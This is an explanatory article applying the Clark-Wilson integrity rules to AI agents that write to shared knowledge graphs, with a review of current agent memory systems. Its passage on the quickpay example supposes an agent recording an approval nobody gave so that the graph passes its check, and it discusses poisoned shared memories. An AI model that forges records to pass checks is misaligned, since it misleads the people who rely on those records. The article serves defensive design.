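# Clark-Wilson integrity rules for AI agents that write to shared knowledge graphs

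## Shared knowledge graphs and the agents that write to them

The Clark-Wilson model is a set of rules for keeping important data correct. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed it in 1987 in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military computer security at the time focused on who could read secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that companies usually care more about who can change records, and how. Their model lets people change important data only by running inspected programs, and no one person may carry out every step of a change.

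Clark and Wilson had clerks and company accounts in mind. By 2026, AI agents were also adding facts to company databases known as knowledge graphs, where other agents look them up. Brown (2026), describing one such database in *Quipu*, observes that most of them keep default settings from when humans curated the data. They accept whatever arrives, treat all writers as equally reliable and leave errors to be cleaned up later.

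### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the triple (billing-api, dependsOn, fastpay) records that a program called billing-api needs a library called fastpay. If you draw each thing as a dot and each relation as an arrow, the triples form a network, which mathematicians call a graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972 and its modern use to Google's announcement of its own Knowledge Graph in 2012. Some knowledge graphs, such as Wikidata, are public, and many companies keep private ones.

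W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the latest draft of the main web standard for graph data, defines an asserted triple as a claim that something is true, and a graph as all of its claims taken together. The standard also lets a writer record that someone claims something without asserting it, but the writer has to choose that form. A plain triple doesn't show whether its claim is a guess or a measured fact.

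A schema defines which kinds of thing and relation a graph may contain and how they fit together. People often call it an ontology, particularly when it also defines its terms. A schema might require that the object of ownedBy be a team. The database could then refuse a triple that makes a library the owner of billing-api, but it would accept one that names the wrong team. Dong (2023) notes in *Generations of Knowledge Graphs* that the ontology is itself a graph and can count as part of the knowledge graph. A company that lets agents write to the graph therefore also has to decide whether they may rewrite its schema.

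Large graphs often need partitions. The W3C standard provides these as named graphs, each a set of triples with its own name. A company could put security decisions in one named graph and agents' working notes in another, with different writers for each. Brown uses named graphs this way, assigning trust and authority to each one. He also warns that standard queries merge named graphs silently, so one query can combine facts from a vetted graph and a quarantined one without showing which graph each fact came from.

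### Coding agents and their shared memory

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through tools, over many steps, with little supervision of each step. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a minimal one called Ark to show the parts. Ark runs on an 18-line loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools for listing files, reading a file, searching for text, running tests and finishing. The model requests one tool, and the program runs it, adds the output to a running record and sends the model the updated context. This repeats until the model asks to finish.

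The model retains nothing between requests. Whatever it appears to remember is text that the program has sent again, and that text is lost when Ark stops. Some other agents keep memory across sessions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of agents' source code, counted five command-line agents that do this and five agents that treat every task as unrelated to the one before. It also describes Prometheus, an agent that keeps a knowledge graph.

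Teams that run many agents have good reason to give them a shared store, because much of what an agent needs to know about a company's software, such as internal programming languages, local conventions, and recent fixes, is absent from public training data. Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026), in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, describe a system at the software company SAP that collects such knowledge so that developers and their agents don't have to keep rediscovering it. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that every agent read the shared store at the start of a session and write to it at the end, so that agents can work together even though they don't remember earlier sessions.

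*Experience Graphs* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent system at Meta that writes low-level code for AI chips. Sessions that could draw on earlier ones took about a tenth as long to reach a target speed and spent 52% less on tokens per valid solution. The study also found that earlier solutions can anchor the search and discourage exploration.

Plain notes would serve some of these purposes. A graph is useful mainly for questions that need a complete answer, such as "Does any live service use a library that nobody has approved?" Adam (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents*, compared a graph of 835 records about an open-source tool with a memory product that retrieves text by similarity of meaning. The two scored about the same on ordinary lookups. On questions that asked for every item in a set, for proof that something was absent, or for the decision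 that had replaced an older one, the graph scored between 0.98 and 1.00 and the memory product between 0.06 and 0.27.

### An example company graph

Suppose a company keeps a graph of its own software. Its billing-api service runs in production, where real customers use it, and takes payments using the fastpay library. The graph holds four kinds of fact about the service and the library.

| Fact | Where it comes from | What a wrong version could do |
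|---|---|---|
| (billing-api, dependsOn, fastpay) | The build file, which lists the libraries a program needs | A security fix for fastpay never reaches billing-api |
| (billing-api, ownedBy, Payments team) | People assign it | Alerts go to a team that cannot act on them |
| (fastpay, approvedFor, production) | A decision by the security team | Unvetted code handles payments |
| A note on billing-api: retries stop at three because the bank rejects a fourth call | Somebody's reasoning, which exists nowhere else | A later agent raises the limit and payments fail |

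Two of the relations, dependsOn and ownedBy, come from real software catalogues such as Backstage, which is open source. Backstage's *Well-known Relations between Catalog Entities* defines dependsOn as a relation in which one thing needs another to function. The ownedBy relation points to the one party, often a team, that bears ultimate responsibility. According to the same page, ownedBy is mainly for display, and automated processes should not use it to grant permissions. Backstage's *Creating the Catalog Graph* advises companies to have people maintain the catalogue files and to use automation at most to draft them, because automation sometimes fails.

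The retry note differs from the others because it explains why retries stop at three, while the code shows only the limit. Adam built his system around records of this kind because code shows what a team decided but not why. If the engineer who dealt with the bank leaves, the note may be the only remaining record of the reason.

The company also has a rule that production services may depend only on approved libraries. This rule is an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every change. In terms of triples, if the graph contains (s, dependsOn, l) for a production service s and a library l, it must also contain (l, approvedFor, production).

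Suppose an agent replaces fastpay with a newer library, quickpay, and records (billing-api, dependsOn, quickpay). The new triple is true because the build file lists quickpay, but the graph now breaks the invariant because nobody has approved quickpay. The agent could restore the invariant by adding (quickpay, approvedFor, production). The graph would then pass every check that uses only the graph, but the company's records would include an approval that no one gave.

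### Why a bad write matters more than a bad answer

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the person who asked may spot it, and the mistake often ends with the session. But a wrong triple stays in the graph, where later agents find it without the conversation that produced it and have little reason to treat it differently from other triples. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, says that a fact one agent writes into a shared store may affect what another agent does.

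Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, measured how often a model repeats false beliefs from a shared store. They ran teams of six agents over the store, then had a separate model answer questions from the store alone. When the store held one false belief and no competing true one, the model repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99% of trials across four families of language model. When the store also held a true belief, 15% of answers gave only the false value, although 46 of the 160 answers gave both values. With three or more false beliefs against one true one, the share of answers giving only the false value rose to 42%.

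That experiment was a harsh test because the model had no other evidence to check. In *MemDoctor* (2026), distorted records raised an agent's failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, and by 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. This suggests that corruption is riskier for some of the company's four facts than for others. An agent that doubts a dependsOn triple can check it against the build file, but it has no other source to check a retry note against.

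Better search does not solve the problem. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that a false fact can be just as relevant, new and recent as the true one, so a search tool that ranks facts by those qualities will return both. An agent also cannot be relied on to discover the mistake through experience. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent that learned building tasks by keeping notes wrote that towers must be thrown rather than placed. Its tower-building score rose significantly after the researchers erased every mention of this idea.

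It is less clear how far errors multiply. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent follows a mistaken rule, the record of its work becomes material for new rules, and the mistake reappears in them. Deleting the original rule leaves the later ones in place. However, the paper's evidence for the loop consists of associations between earlier and later rules, and Li and colleagues found a weaker effect in their own setting. When they stopped Claude-based agents from reading the shared store, the agents proposed about three quarters fewer claims, but false writes only fell from 28 to 27. The falsehoods came from source material the researchers had given the agents, and reading the store only led agents to add their agreement. If that holds more widely, most of the harm comes from the first false write, and the best time to catch it is before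 it enters the store. Brown also stresses that reviewing facts after they are written lets other agents use them in the meantime.

### Two ideas from accounting

Accountants dealt with versions of both quickpay problems, the broken rule and the invented approval, long before computers. Double-entry bookkeeping, which was widespread in Italy by the late thirteenth century, addresses the broken rule by recording every transaction as two entries that must balance. A company that writes a cheque enters the payment in its cash account and makes a matching entry under accounts payable. If a clerk enters only half of this, the books don't balance, and a checker can find the error without knowing anything about the payment. Clark and Wilson generalised the idea into the well-formed transaction, an operation that preserves the consistency of the data. Users may change data only through such operations.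 In the company graph, one such operation would add a dependsOn triple for a production service only if the library already had its approvedFor triple. This would have prevented the switch to quickpay without an approval, but it would not have stopped an agent that wrote the approval first.

Books can balance even when they record things that never happened, so companies divide purchasing among several people. One person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice, and someone else authorises payment once the earlier steps are complete. A clerk who controlled all four steps could order from a fictitious company, record a delivery that never came and pay the bill. The entries would match, and a computer cannot check them against what is in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson argue that with separate people at each step, the records should match the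 world unless some of those people conspire. They call this segregation of duty, also known as separation of duty. US federal agencies still work under the principle. It appears in GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, and according to GAO's *The Green Book*, the 2025 edition took effect with fiscal year 2026. In the graph, an agent that wants to use quickpay should therefore not be the one that records quickpay's approval.

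### Certification and approval

Certifying a procedure means judging that if the data is valid before it runs, the data will always be valid afterwards. People usually do this by hand, and must repeat it whenever the program changes. Approving a write means judging that one particular change may go ahead. Enforcement covers the checks that the system makes every time without human judgement, such as whether a change came through a certified procedure.

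In an accounts department, an auditor certifies the payment software by inspecting it, and may never see the invoice for a particular payment. A manager approves that payment by signing off the invoice, which doesn't require understanding the software.

In the Clark-Wilson model, someone certifies the procedure an agent uses to write to the graph, not each write. A write is acceptable because it went through that procedure under the right conditions. Approval is a separate judgement, and whether a write needs it depends on the fact being recorded. A certified procedure that copies dependencies out of a build file may need no approval for each triple, whereas an approvedFor triple exists only to record that somebody with the authority to decide has given approval.

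A company that confuses the two might send every write to a person. It would then lose the main saving in work that certification offers, and Brown expects agents to produce plausible but sometimes wrong facts faster than any review process can clear them. Or the company might only certify its procedures, and could end up with a faultless program for recording security approvals that any agent can run.

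SAP's system has elements of both. A contributor approves each candidate note before it leaves their machine. The developers also tested the system's security filter on 56 invented cases and found no unsafe acceptances. This is only a modest step towards certifying the filter because, as Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge, the developers wrote the test cases themselves.

A single write can also involve both judgements. When a security engineer marks quickpay as approved for production, she supplies the approval through a procedure that somebody else has certified. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, a person who can certify a procedure may not run it.

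## The nine Clark-Wilson rules

The ban on running a procedure that you can certify is part of one of the nine Clark-Wilson rules. Five are certification rules, C1 to C5, which people satisfy by inspecting programs and lists. The other four are enforcement rules, E1 to E4, which the system applies automatically every time. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprinted Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper with the findings of a workshop held in October 1987 to test the model.

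### Data, procedures and rules

Clark and Wilson divide data into two kinds. A constrained data item is one that the integrity policy protects, such as the approvedFor triples in the company graph. An unconstrained data item is anything outside the policy, such as text a user types or a web page an agent reads.

Two kinds of program work on constrained data. A transformation procedure changes the data and is the formal version of the well-formed transaction. An integrity verification procedure checks that the data are in a valid state when it runs. Suppose the company considers its graph valid when the graph satisfies the invariant about approved libraries. Its verification procedure would search for production services that depend on unapproved libraries. Its transformation procedures would include record-dependency, which adds a production service's dependsOn triple only if the library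 is already approved, and record-approval, which adds an approvedFor triple.

| Rule | What it requires | Example in the company graph |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must properly establish that all constrained data are valid when they run | Someone confirms that the search for unapproved libraries would find them all |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure must turn valid data into valid data, and a security officer must list the data it is certified for | Someone inspects record-dependency and lists the triples it may use |
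| C3 | The list of who may run what must separate duties | Someone confirms that no agent can both adopt a library and approve it |
| C4 | Each transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log for people to reconstruct what it did | record-dependency logs each triple it adds |
| C5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained data must turn every possible input into valid constrained data or reject it | record-dependency rejects the name of a library that does not exist |
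| E1 | The system lets only certified procedures change constrained data, and only the data listed for them | The database refuses a direct edit to a dependsOn triple |
| E2 | The system lets a user run a procedure on particular data only if an access relation allows it | The database refuses a coding agent that tries to run record-approval |
| E3 | The system authenticates each user who tries to run a procedure | An agent must prove which agent it is |
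| E4 | Only someone who can certify a procedure may change the lists that govern it, and that person may not run it | The engineer who certifies record-approval cannot use it to approve quickpay |

The access relation in rule E2 has the form (user, procedure, (data item, data item, ...)). The company might have these two:

- (coding-agent, record-dependency, (dependsOn triples, approvedFor triples))
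- (security-engineer, record-approval, (approvedFor triples))

The list of data covers everything the procedure may refer to on the user's behalf, so the coding agent's entry includes approvedFor triples even though record-dependency only reads them. The entry lets the agent run that one procedure but doesn't give it general permission to write dependsOn triples, so what the agent can read or change depends on what the procedure does.

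Each entry needs to name the user, the procedure and the data together. Suppose a trainee may run record-approval only on a practice copy of the company's graph, while the security engineer may run it on the real graph. If the system kept one list of which users may run which procedures and another of which procedures may change which data, the first would allow the trainee to run record-approval and the second would allow record-approval to change the real graph. The trainee could then approve libraries for production. A three-part entry would prevent this by allowing the trainee to run record-approval only on the practice copy.

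### Why the data stay valid

Clark and Wilson's argument that the data stay valid resembles mathematical induction, which proves something about every step in a sequence by proving it for the start and then showing that each step preserves it. Call the state of the constrained data s₀ when the verification procedure runs, and s₁, s₂ and so on after each later change. The argument needs four premises:

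- The starting state, s₀, is valid.
- A transformation procedure that starts from a valid state ends in a valid state.
- Nothing except a transformation procedure can change the constrained data.
- The procedures run one at a time.

The last two premises mean that each state comes from running one procedure on the state before it. Since s₀ is valid, s₁ must be valid, and therefore s₂ and every later state, so nobody has to inspect the individual changes.

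Rule C1 supplies the valid starting state. Suppose the company skips verification and imports an old catalogue in which a production service already depends on an unapproved library. The graph would still be invalid even if record-dependency ran correctly every time, because rule C2 covers only what a procedure does to data that were valid beforehand. Clark and Wilson later pointed out that an empty database would also be a valid starting point, since it contains nothing that could be wrong. They still wanted verification procedures as a practical safeguard, much as companies audit even carefully kept books every year.

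Rules C2 and C5 together ensure that each procedure preserves validity. Without C2, the company might install a version of record-dependency that never looks up approvals, and its first run could break the invariant. C5 is needed because procedures take in unvetted material. A procedure might handle every library name its developers tried and still fail on a name that matches two libraries, so the rule covers every possible input.

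Rule E1 allows only certified procedures to change the data. If a coding agent could send its own commands to the database, it could add (billing-api, dependsOn, quickpay) without running record-dependency, and certifying record-dependency would not protect the data. Rule E4 prevents an agent from adding its own script to the list of certified procedures. Otherwise, the agent could change the data through that script without violating E1.

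None of the nine rules requires procedures to run one at a time. Clark and Wilson addressed this in a footnote, noting that most database systems of the time could already make procedures behave as if they had run in sequence. The company would need that feature. Suppose it also has a procedure, withdraw-approval, that deletes a library's approval after checking that no production service uses the library. Quickpay is approved, but no service uses it yet. An agent runs record-dependency to add quickpay to billing-api while an engineer runs withdraw-approval on quickpay. If both procedures make their checks before either writes, both checks pass. The graph then has a production service that depends on an unapproved library, although each procedure would have preserved validity if run alone.

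The workshop's assurance group, which studied how predictable such a system's behaviour could be, criticised the model for omitting assurance. The group added that the machinery for coordinating procedures would consist of more procedures and data that someone would have to certify. It also doubted that a long series of individually valid procedures would keep a whole system valid.

Even if the induction holds, it guarantees only that the data meets the company's definition of valid, and valid data can still include an invented approval. The remaining rules address this kind of problem. E2 and C3 restrict who can run record-approval, E3 stops one user from posing as another, and C4 lets people trace a false approval afterwards.

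### Moving work from certification to enforcement

Clark and Wilson wanted to keep certification rules to a minimum because certifying every new version of a program is complex and prone to error. The enforcement rules don't depend on the application, so the same mechanism can serve a payroll system and a knowledge graph.

Clark and Wilson's main example concerns the order in which procedures run. Suppose the company wants a security scan before every approval. In most systems of the time, it would have had to store a record of completed scans as constrained data and write a test of that record into the approval procedure. The policy would then be hidden inside a program, so whoever certified the program would have to find the test and confirm that it worked. If the company could give the system an explicit rule that scans come before approvals, the system could enforce the order itself.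 Clark and Wilson called this shift an important goal for research. After the workshop they went further and said the most important next contribution would be to automate the jobs that their model left to people with special privileges.

Another workshop group worried that labelling a rule "certification" might discourage people from trying to enforce it. The group thought that systems might eventually enforce two of the C rules. William Murray of Ernst & Whinney, who wrote the group's report, proposed that organisations explicitly list which permissions conflict and have the system enforce the list. This would help with C3, although someone would still have to decide what belonged on the list. Murray argued that checking for conflicts by hand would become overwhelming once there were hundreds of data objects.

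At a follow-up workshop in January 1989, Maria Pozzo and Steve Crocker presented a plan to automate part of certification. Ruthberg and Polk (1989) summarise the plan in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*. A filter program would check whether each candidate procedure changed only the data it was supposed to change, and did so in line with the integrity policy. This is easier than proving the procedure correct in every respect. But Pozzo and Crocker concluded that no single policy could cover a wide range of applications, so people would still have to tell the filter what to accept.

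### Biba's levels and Lipner's variant

The Bell-LaPadula model of 1973, which grew out of military work on secrecy, gives programs and data levels such as Secret and Top Secret. A program may not read data above its own level or write data below it, so secrets cannot leak downwards. *Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, describes Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model as the same idea upside down. Biba's levels measure how far people can trust the data, and a program may not read data below its level or write data above it. For example, an electricity company might let its power-dispatch and metering systems send information to customer billing but block any flow the other way.

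Anderson and colleagues also describe LOMAC, a Linux extension based on such levels. When a program receives network traffic, LOMAC lowers the program's level, so an attacker who then takes control of the program still cannot change important system files such as the password file.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies similar ideas to AI agents. It cites Biba's model as the precursor of its rule that a memory can be denied any authority over actions because of its origin. It cites Clark and Wilson's model as the precursor of its requirement that at least two independent parties support any increase in that authority.

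One of Clark and Wilson's two objections to relying on Biba's model was that only a security officer or a specially trusted process could move data up a level. In their own model, unconstrained data are the lower level and constrained data the higher one, and ordinary work constantly turns unconstrained data into constrained data. They thought Biba's restriction was unrealistic because data entry is the most common thing systems do, and the security model ought to cover it. Their rule C5 covers it by having someone certify the procedure that accepts the data. The same objection applies to coding agents. Under Biba's rules, an agent that had read a web page would drop to a low level, and anything it then tried to record in the protected part of the graph would need an exception.

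Clark and Wilson also objected that Biba's model has no equivalent of rule E1. Integrity levels could stop a low-integrity agent from changing approvals, but a high-integrity agent could change them in any way, because nothing would restrict it to record-approval.

Steven Lipner's *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications* (1982) came closer to what Clark and Wilson wanted. It started from the same military approach, which sorts people and data by category as well as level. Young's *Lecture 23* lists the commercial practices Lipner had in mind: users run existing production software and do not write their own, programmers test their work on a separate system, and programs enter production only through a controlled and audited process.

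Clark and Wilson agreed with Lipner that only certified production programs should change data. They objected that his model attaches lists of users to programs and to data separately, and cannot attach a list of programs to a data item. Someone with access to two production programs and to the approvedFor triples could therefore use either program on those triples, even if only one was meant for approvals. Lipner also produced a version that added Biba's levels. Clark and Wilson considered it a closer approximation but thought it still could not express rule E1 effectively.

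Some researchers still saw a use for the older controls despite these differences. Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems showed that the Clark-Wilson model could fit into Biba's framework, although Murray's group did not find this particularly useful. According to Ruthberg and Polk, most computer security specialists had concluded by 1989 that military-style access controls were unsuitable for protecting integrity. William Shockley disagreed, arguing that people should use the imperfect controls they had until better ones arrived. A company could also combine the two approaches, using levels to keep untrusted material away from important data and certified procedures to let some of it through.

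### The verdict of the 1987 workshop

The workshop brought together 38 researchers, system designers, security managers and consultants. In the summary that Katzke and Ruthberg published, Donn Parker and Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International reported general agreement that the model was "a useful first approximation" and needed much more work. Participants found it neither completely consistent nor complete. At the closing session, someone proposed calling it a coherent and useful foundation, but objections defeated the proposal. The session's rules permitted only negative comments, so it was a poor guide to overall opinion.

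Some of the criticism concerned overlap between the rules. Clark and Wilson had already conceded that E1 is formally unnecessary, because every access relation in E2 also names a procedure and its data. They kept E1 partly to show that protecting the data's internal consistency is a separate problem from deciding who may act. They also expected the lists to be shorter if both kinds were used.

The workshop's auditing group argued that E4 was also a special case of E2. The list of permissions is data that a procedure changes, so an access relation could reserve that procedure for the security officer. But this covers only part of E4. The ban on running a procedure that you can certify would have to come from another rule, most naturally the separation of duties in C3. The auditing group wanted to delete C3 too, again as a case of E2. That is harder to accept, because someone still has to judge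 whether the list of permissions is any good. The system would enforce a list that gave one agent every permission just as strictly as a careful one.

More importantly, the assurance group was far more confident about enforcement than about certification. It looked at mechanisms in a range of secure systems, from paper designs to products already on sale, and found several that could enforce the E rules, so it declared enforcement "a solved problem". For certification, it thought Clark and Wilson had defined "valid" and "well formed" much too vaguely, and it challenged them to work through a real system. It also asked for a computer-checked induction proof, even if only for a trivial system.

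The group qualified "solved" by stressing that a strong program on a weak operating system inherits the system's weaknesses. In the company's case, E1 would fail if an agent could bypass the database software and edit the files that store the graph.

The 1989 workshop also suggests that enforcement was less settled in practice. Participants agreed that the field still needed ways to implement the three-part access relations. Rae Burns, who presented a paper there, thought databases were the natural place for the model because they could already express constrained data and both kinds of procedure, whereas operating systems could not do so directly. The database discussion group agreed that existing database mechanisms could help control integrity but wanted more effective and flexible ones.

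### Clark and Wilson's revision

After the first workshop, Clark and Wilson accepted that "framework" might be a better word than "model" for their work. They developed it further in *Evolution of a Model for Computer Integrity*, written for the 1989 workshop and reprinted by Ruthberg and Polk. The paper describes the three-part access relation as the feature that most distinguishes their approach, and argues that a system without it cannot effectively ensure that only certified procedures can change data.

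Separation of duties also strengthens rule E3, because an employee who has a colleague's password can act as two people. Clark and Wilson therefore thought passwords inadequate where integrity matters a great deal, and recommended physical devices that answer a cryptographic challenge. People can lend these devices too, but that takes more effort than telling someone a password.

The original rules concentrated on restricting change to certified procedures. The revision treats this as one of four ways to keep data consistent. A system can also prevent change altogether, bind data unforgeably to its author, or require different people to carry out different parts of a change. Clark and Wilson recommended binding data to its author when the data has little internal structure, and their example was an essay on market opportunities. The retry note in the company graph has the same problem. No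 procedure can verify from the graph alone whether the bank rejects a fourth call, but the system can reliably record who wrote the note and whether anyone has changed it since.

The revision also splits the certification of a transformation procedure into two questions. One is whether the program meets its specification, and the other is whether the specification matches the real process. Suppose the company specifies that record-dependency should copy every library in a build file. If the file also lists libraries that developers use only for testing, the program could meet its specification and still record that billing-api needs those libraries in production. Testing the program against its specification would not reveal the mistake, so someone who knows how the company builds its software would have to notice it.

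## How coding agents write to shared stores today

Coding agents can add and delete facts directly in some shared stores. In others, their writes go through a person or another program. Some stores take their facts from source code, so an agent can change the graph only by changing the code.

### Direct writes to a graph

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Its maintainers publish example servers, including a memory server that keeps a true knowledge graph. The graph consists of entities, relations between them, and observations, which are short notes about an entity. In the company graph, billing-api would be an entity, dependsOn a relation and the retry note an observation. Conare's catalogue page *Knowledge Graph Memory Server MCP Server* lists nine tools for agents. Six of them change the graph, three by adding entities, relations and observations,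 and three by deleting them.

Archestra's *Model Context Protocol Servers* reproduces a suggested prompt that tells the model to update the memory whenever a conversation yields new information. The model decides what to record and saves it to the server with a single tool call. According to the tool descriptions on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the server ignores a new entity if its name already exists and skips duplicate relations. But it would accept (quickpay, approvedFor, production) from any connected agent. An agent could also delete fastpay, and the server would remove fastpay's relations too.

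The graph is stored in an ordinary text file. A course guide from VIPS describes this as an advantage because people can easily audit and edit the graph by hand. This storage method also breaks rule E1, because any program with access to the file can change the graph without using the server's tools.

A company could add a control outside the server. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) surveys the controls in current coding agents and reports that Cline's approval policies can depend on the tool and the circumstances. Such a policy would have to check the contents of each call, because an agent would use the same tool, create_relations, to record both dependencies and approvals.

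### GitHub Copilot Memory

GitHub's Copilot agents share a store of facts called Copilot Memory. Each fact is a piece of text with citations to lines of code. No relations connect the facts, so the store is not a knowledge graph. The code review agent can use what the coding agent has learned.

Tiferet Gazit of GitHub describes the write path in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. An agent calls a storage tool when it finds something likely to matter in later tasks. In her example, a review agent notices that a version number has to match in three files. The agent records a subject, the fact, the three locations and a reason for remembering it. The system doesn't check the fact against the code at this stage.

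According to *About GitHub Copilot Memory*, part of GitHub's documentation, Copilot creates facts about a repository, the store that holds a project's code, only in response to users who have write access to it and have memory switched on. On company plans, an administrator must enable the feature first. The permission prompt for storing a memory now shows whether the entry will be a private preference or a fact that every contributor can see, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

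The main check comes later, when another agent wants to use the fact. The system puts the most recent facts into the agent's prompt and tells the agent to look at the cited code before relying on a fact. If the code contradicts the fact, or a citation points to a location that doesn't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a correction. *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, a page in the code editor's documentation, describes a newer arrangement in which agents can also upvote facts they have verified and downvote ones that are out of date.

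GitHub's documentation states that Copilot uses only validated facts, but the validation Gazit describes is an instruction to a language model. To enforce it in Clark and Wilson's sense, the system itself would have to withhold each fact until it passed the check.

GitHub tested the arrangement by seeding repositories with false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent locations. GitHub reports that agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case, but it doesn't say how many cases there were. These falsehoods were also fairly easy to catch, because the code exposed each one. A harder case would be a false note that the bank accepts ten calls, with a citation to the line that sets billing-api's retry limit. That line exists and is relevant, but it doesn't show how many calls the bank accepts.

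The store seems to help in ordinary use. In a trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) when it had memories and 83% when it did not. With memories, positive feedback on the review agent's comments rose from 75% to 77%. A false fact could still cause occasional harm despite these average gains.

When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in January, it said that memories expired automatically after 28 days. According to VS Code's current documentation, the limit applies to entries that go unused for 28 days, and successful validation and use can reset the timer. An entry that agents keep using can therefore last indefinitely, but an accurate entry about a yearly task, such as renewing a security certificate, could disappear long before anyone needs it again.

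People can remove facts sooner, but asking an agent to forget one only downvotes it. A repository administrator has to delete it in the settings, where administrators can also review the facts currently in the store. Switching memory off for a repository stops agents from reading or adding facts but doesn't delete existing ones. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) announced an export of users' personal preferences for auditing. For repository facts, administrators have the current list, which doesn't show past changes.

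VS Code also has an experimental option that keeps repository facts in a file alongside the code. The company's memory policies on GitHub don't apply to this file, and any program that can edit the project's files can change it without the storage tool. Changes to the file can go through the team's normal code review, though. VS Code recommends keeping reviewed team requirements in the project's documentation, and treats memory as a place for knowledge the team hasn't reviewed yet.

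### SAP's curated memory

At SAP, more happens between an agent's note and the shared store. Dhanyamraju and Raghav describe the following steps:

1. The coding agent writes a lesson into a local notes file while it works.
2. When the agent finishes its task, a script compares the notes with an earlier copy and asks the developer for permission to send the changes.
3. An "enrichment" agent on the server turns the changes into questions and answers, or discards them if they contain nothing reusable.
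4. A second agent adds labels, and a third scans for risks such as exposed passwords, personal data and unsafe code.
5. A fourth agent looks for duplicates and links the new memory to related ones.
6. The system calculates a trust score and saves the memory.

The developer gives permission in step 2, before the enrichment agent rewrites her notes, so she approves sharing the changes but not the text that other agents will read. The enrichment agent has instructions not to add claims that the notes don't support, but no person has to check the result before the system saves it. All four curation agents run on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may miss the same errors.

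By 22 July 2026 the system had processed 900 contributions from selected teams. Of these, 483 were productive, yielding 1,144 memories with 7,863 links between them, about seven per memory. The links make the store resemble a graph, but each memory is a whole question and answer. A query could follow links to related advice, but it couldn't reliably find every production service that depends on an unapproved library.

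The other 417 contributions yielded nothing. The developers couldn't tell which stage had dropped them because the system didn't record it. Early reviews suggested that almost all of those examined repeated existing knowledge. The system also discards the security scan's findings after acting on them. Each memory keeps a reference to its source and contributor, so people can trace where it came from. But rule C4 would require enough information to fully reconstruct why the system let it in, and the system doesn't keep that.

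The developers tested the security scan on 56 cases they had invented, 33 with a planted risk and 23 harmless, and ran the set three times. Of the 168 decisions, 135 were appropriate, 32 were more cautious than necessary but kept the memory, and one blocked a harmless memory. The developers also decided which outcomes counted as acceptable.

In 19 of the 56 cases, the scan took different actions on different runs with the same input and settings. For example, it might block a memory on one run and rewrite it on the next. The variation never led to an unsafe acceptance, but it makes the scan harder to certify than a conventional program, because passing a case once doesn't guarantee the same action next time.

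The scan is mostly about security, and Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that a memory can pass if it is wrong but not suspicious. The system then relies on votes from agents and people to lower the memory's trust score. The score runs from 0 to 10. Up to four points come from the memory's age and whether it includes an example and caveats. Agents' votes contribute 4B points and people's votes contribute 2B points, where B is calculated separately for each group:

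B = (upvotes + m/2) / (total votes + m)

The constant m, which is 10 for agents and 3 for people, limits the effect of the first few votes. With no votes, B is one half, so a recent memory with an example and caveats starts at 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Three upvotes from agents and one from a person would raise the score only to 7.71, so a few accounts would find it hard to inflate. If those four votes were downvotes, the score would fall only to 6.29, so a well-presented falsehood would keep a fairly high score until many more readers noticed the problem.

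### Promotion by people in cq

Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, developed cq to let coding agents share lessons from past failures. Each lesson has a summary, a fuller explanation and a recommended action. According to Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* page, when an agent proposes a lesson, cq saves it in a private store on the developer's machine with a confidence of 0.5. Before the lesson can enter the organisation's shared store, it joins a queue and a person must approve it. Agents that later use the lesson can confirm that it works or flag it as wrong or out of date.

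The reviewer in cq sees the lesson as a candidate for the shared store, whereas SAP's developer approves raw material for it. cq's design also records who approved each promotion and when. However, *Architecture* doesn't require a separate reviewer, so developers could approve lessons that their own agents proposed.

An outside review of the code for this design, titled *cq*, found working local stores, agent tools and a private review queue. It classed the integrations for automatic safety checks and the decentralised identity system as still mostly future work.

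Human approval can also become a formality. Mozilla.ai's *First Line of Defense for cq* warns that developers may trust a proposed lesson too readily when approving it takes only a quick look and a click. Mozilla.ai therefore added a check that sorts lessons into clean, mildly concerning and seriously concerning, and suggests a rewrite for the most serious cases, but it concedes that a developer with a deadline may still approve lessons without scrutiny. Dhanyamraju and Raghav add that human review is hard to scale across a large organisation, and that an agent concentrating on its task may never propose a useful lesson. SAP's script addresses the second problem by starting the contribution automatically.

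The cq design also expires unused lessons. If nobody looks up or confirms a lesson within a period the organisation sets, cq hides it but keeps a record, which would preserve more evidence for a later investigation than deleting the lesson.

### Graphs from source code

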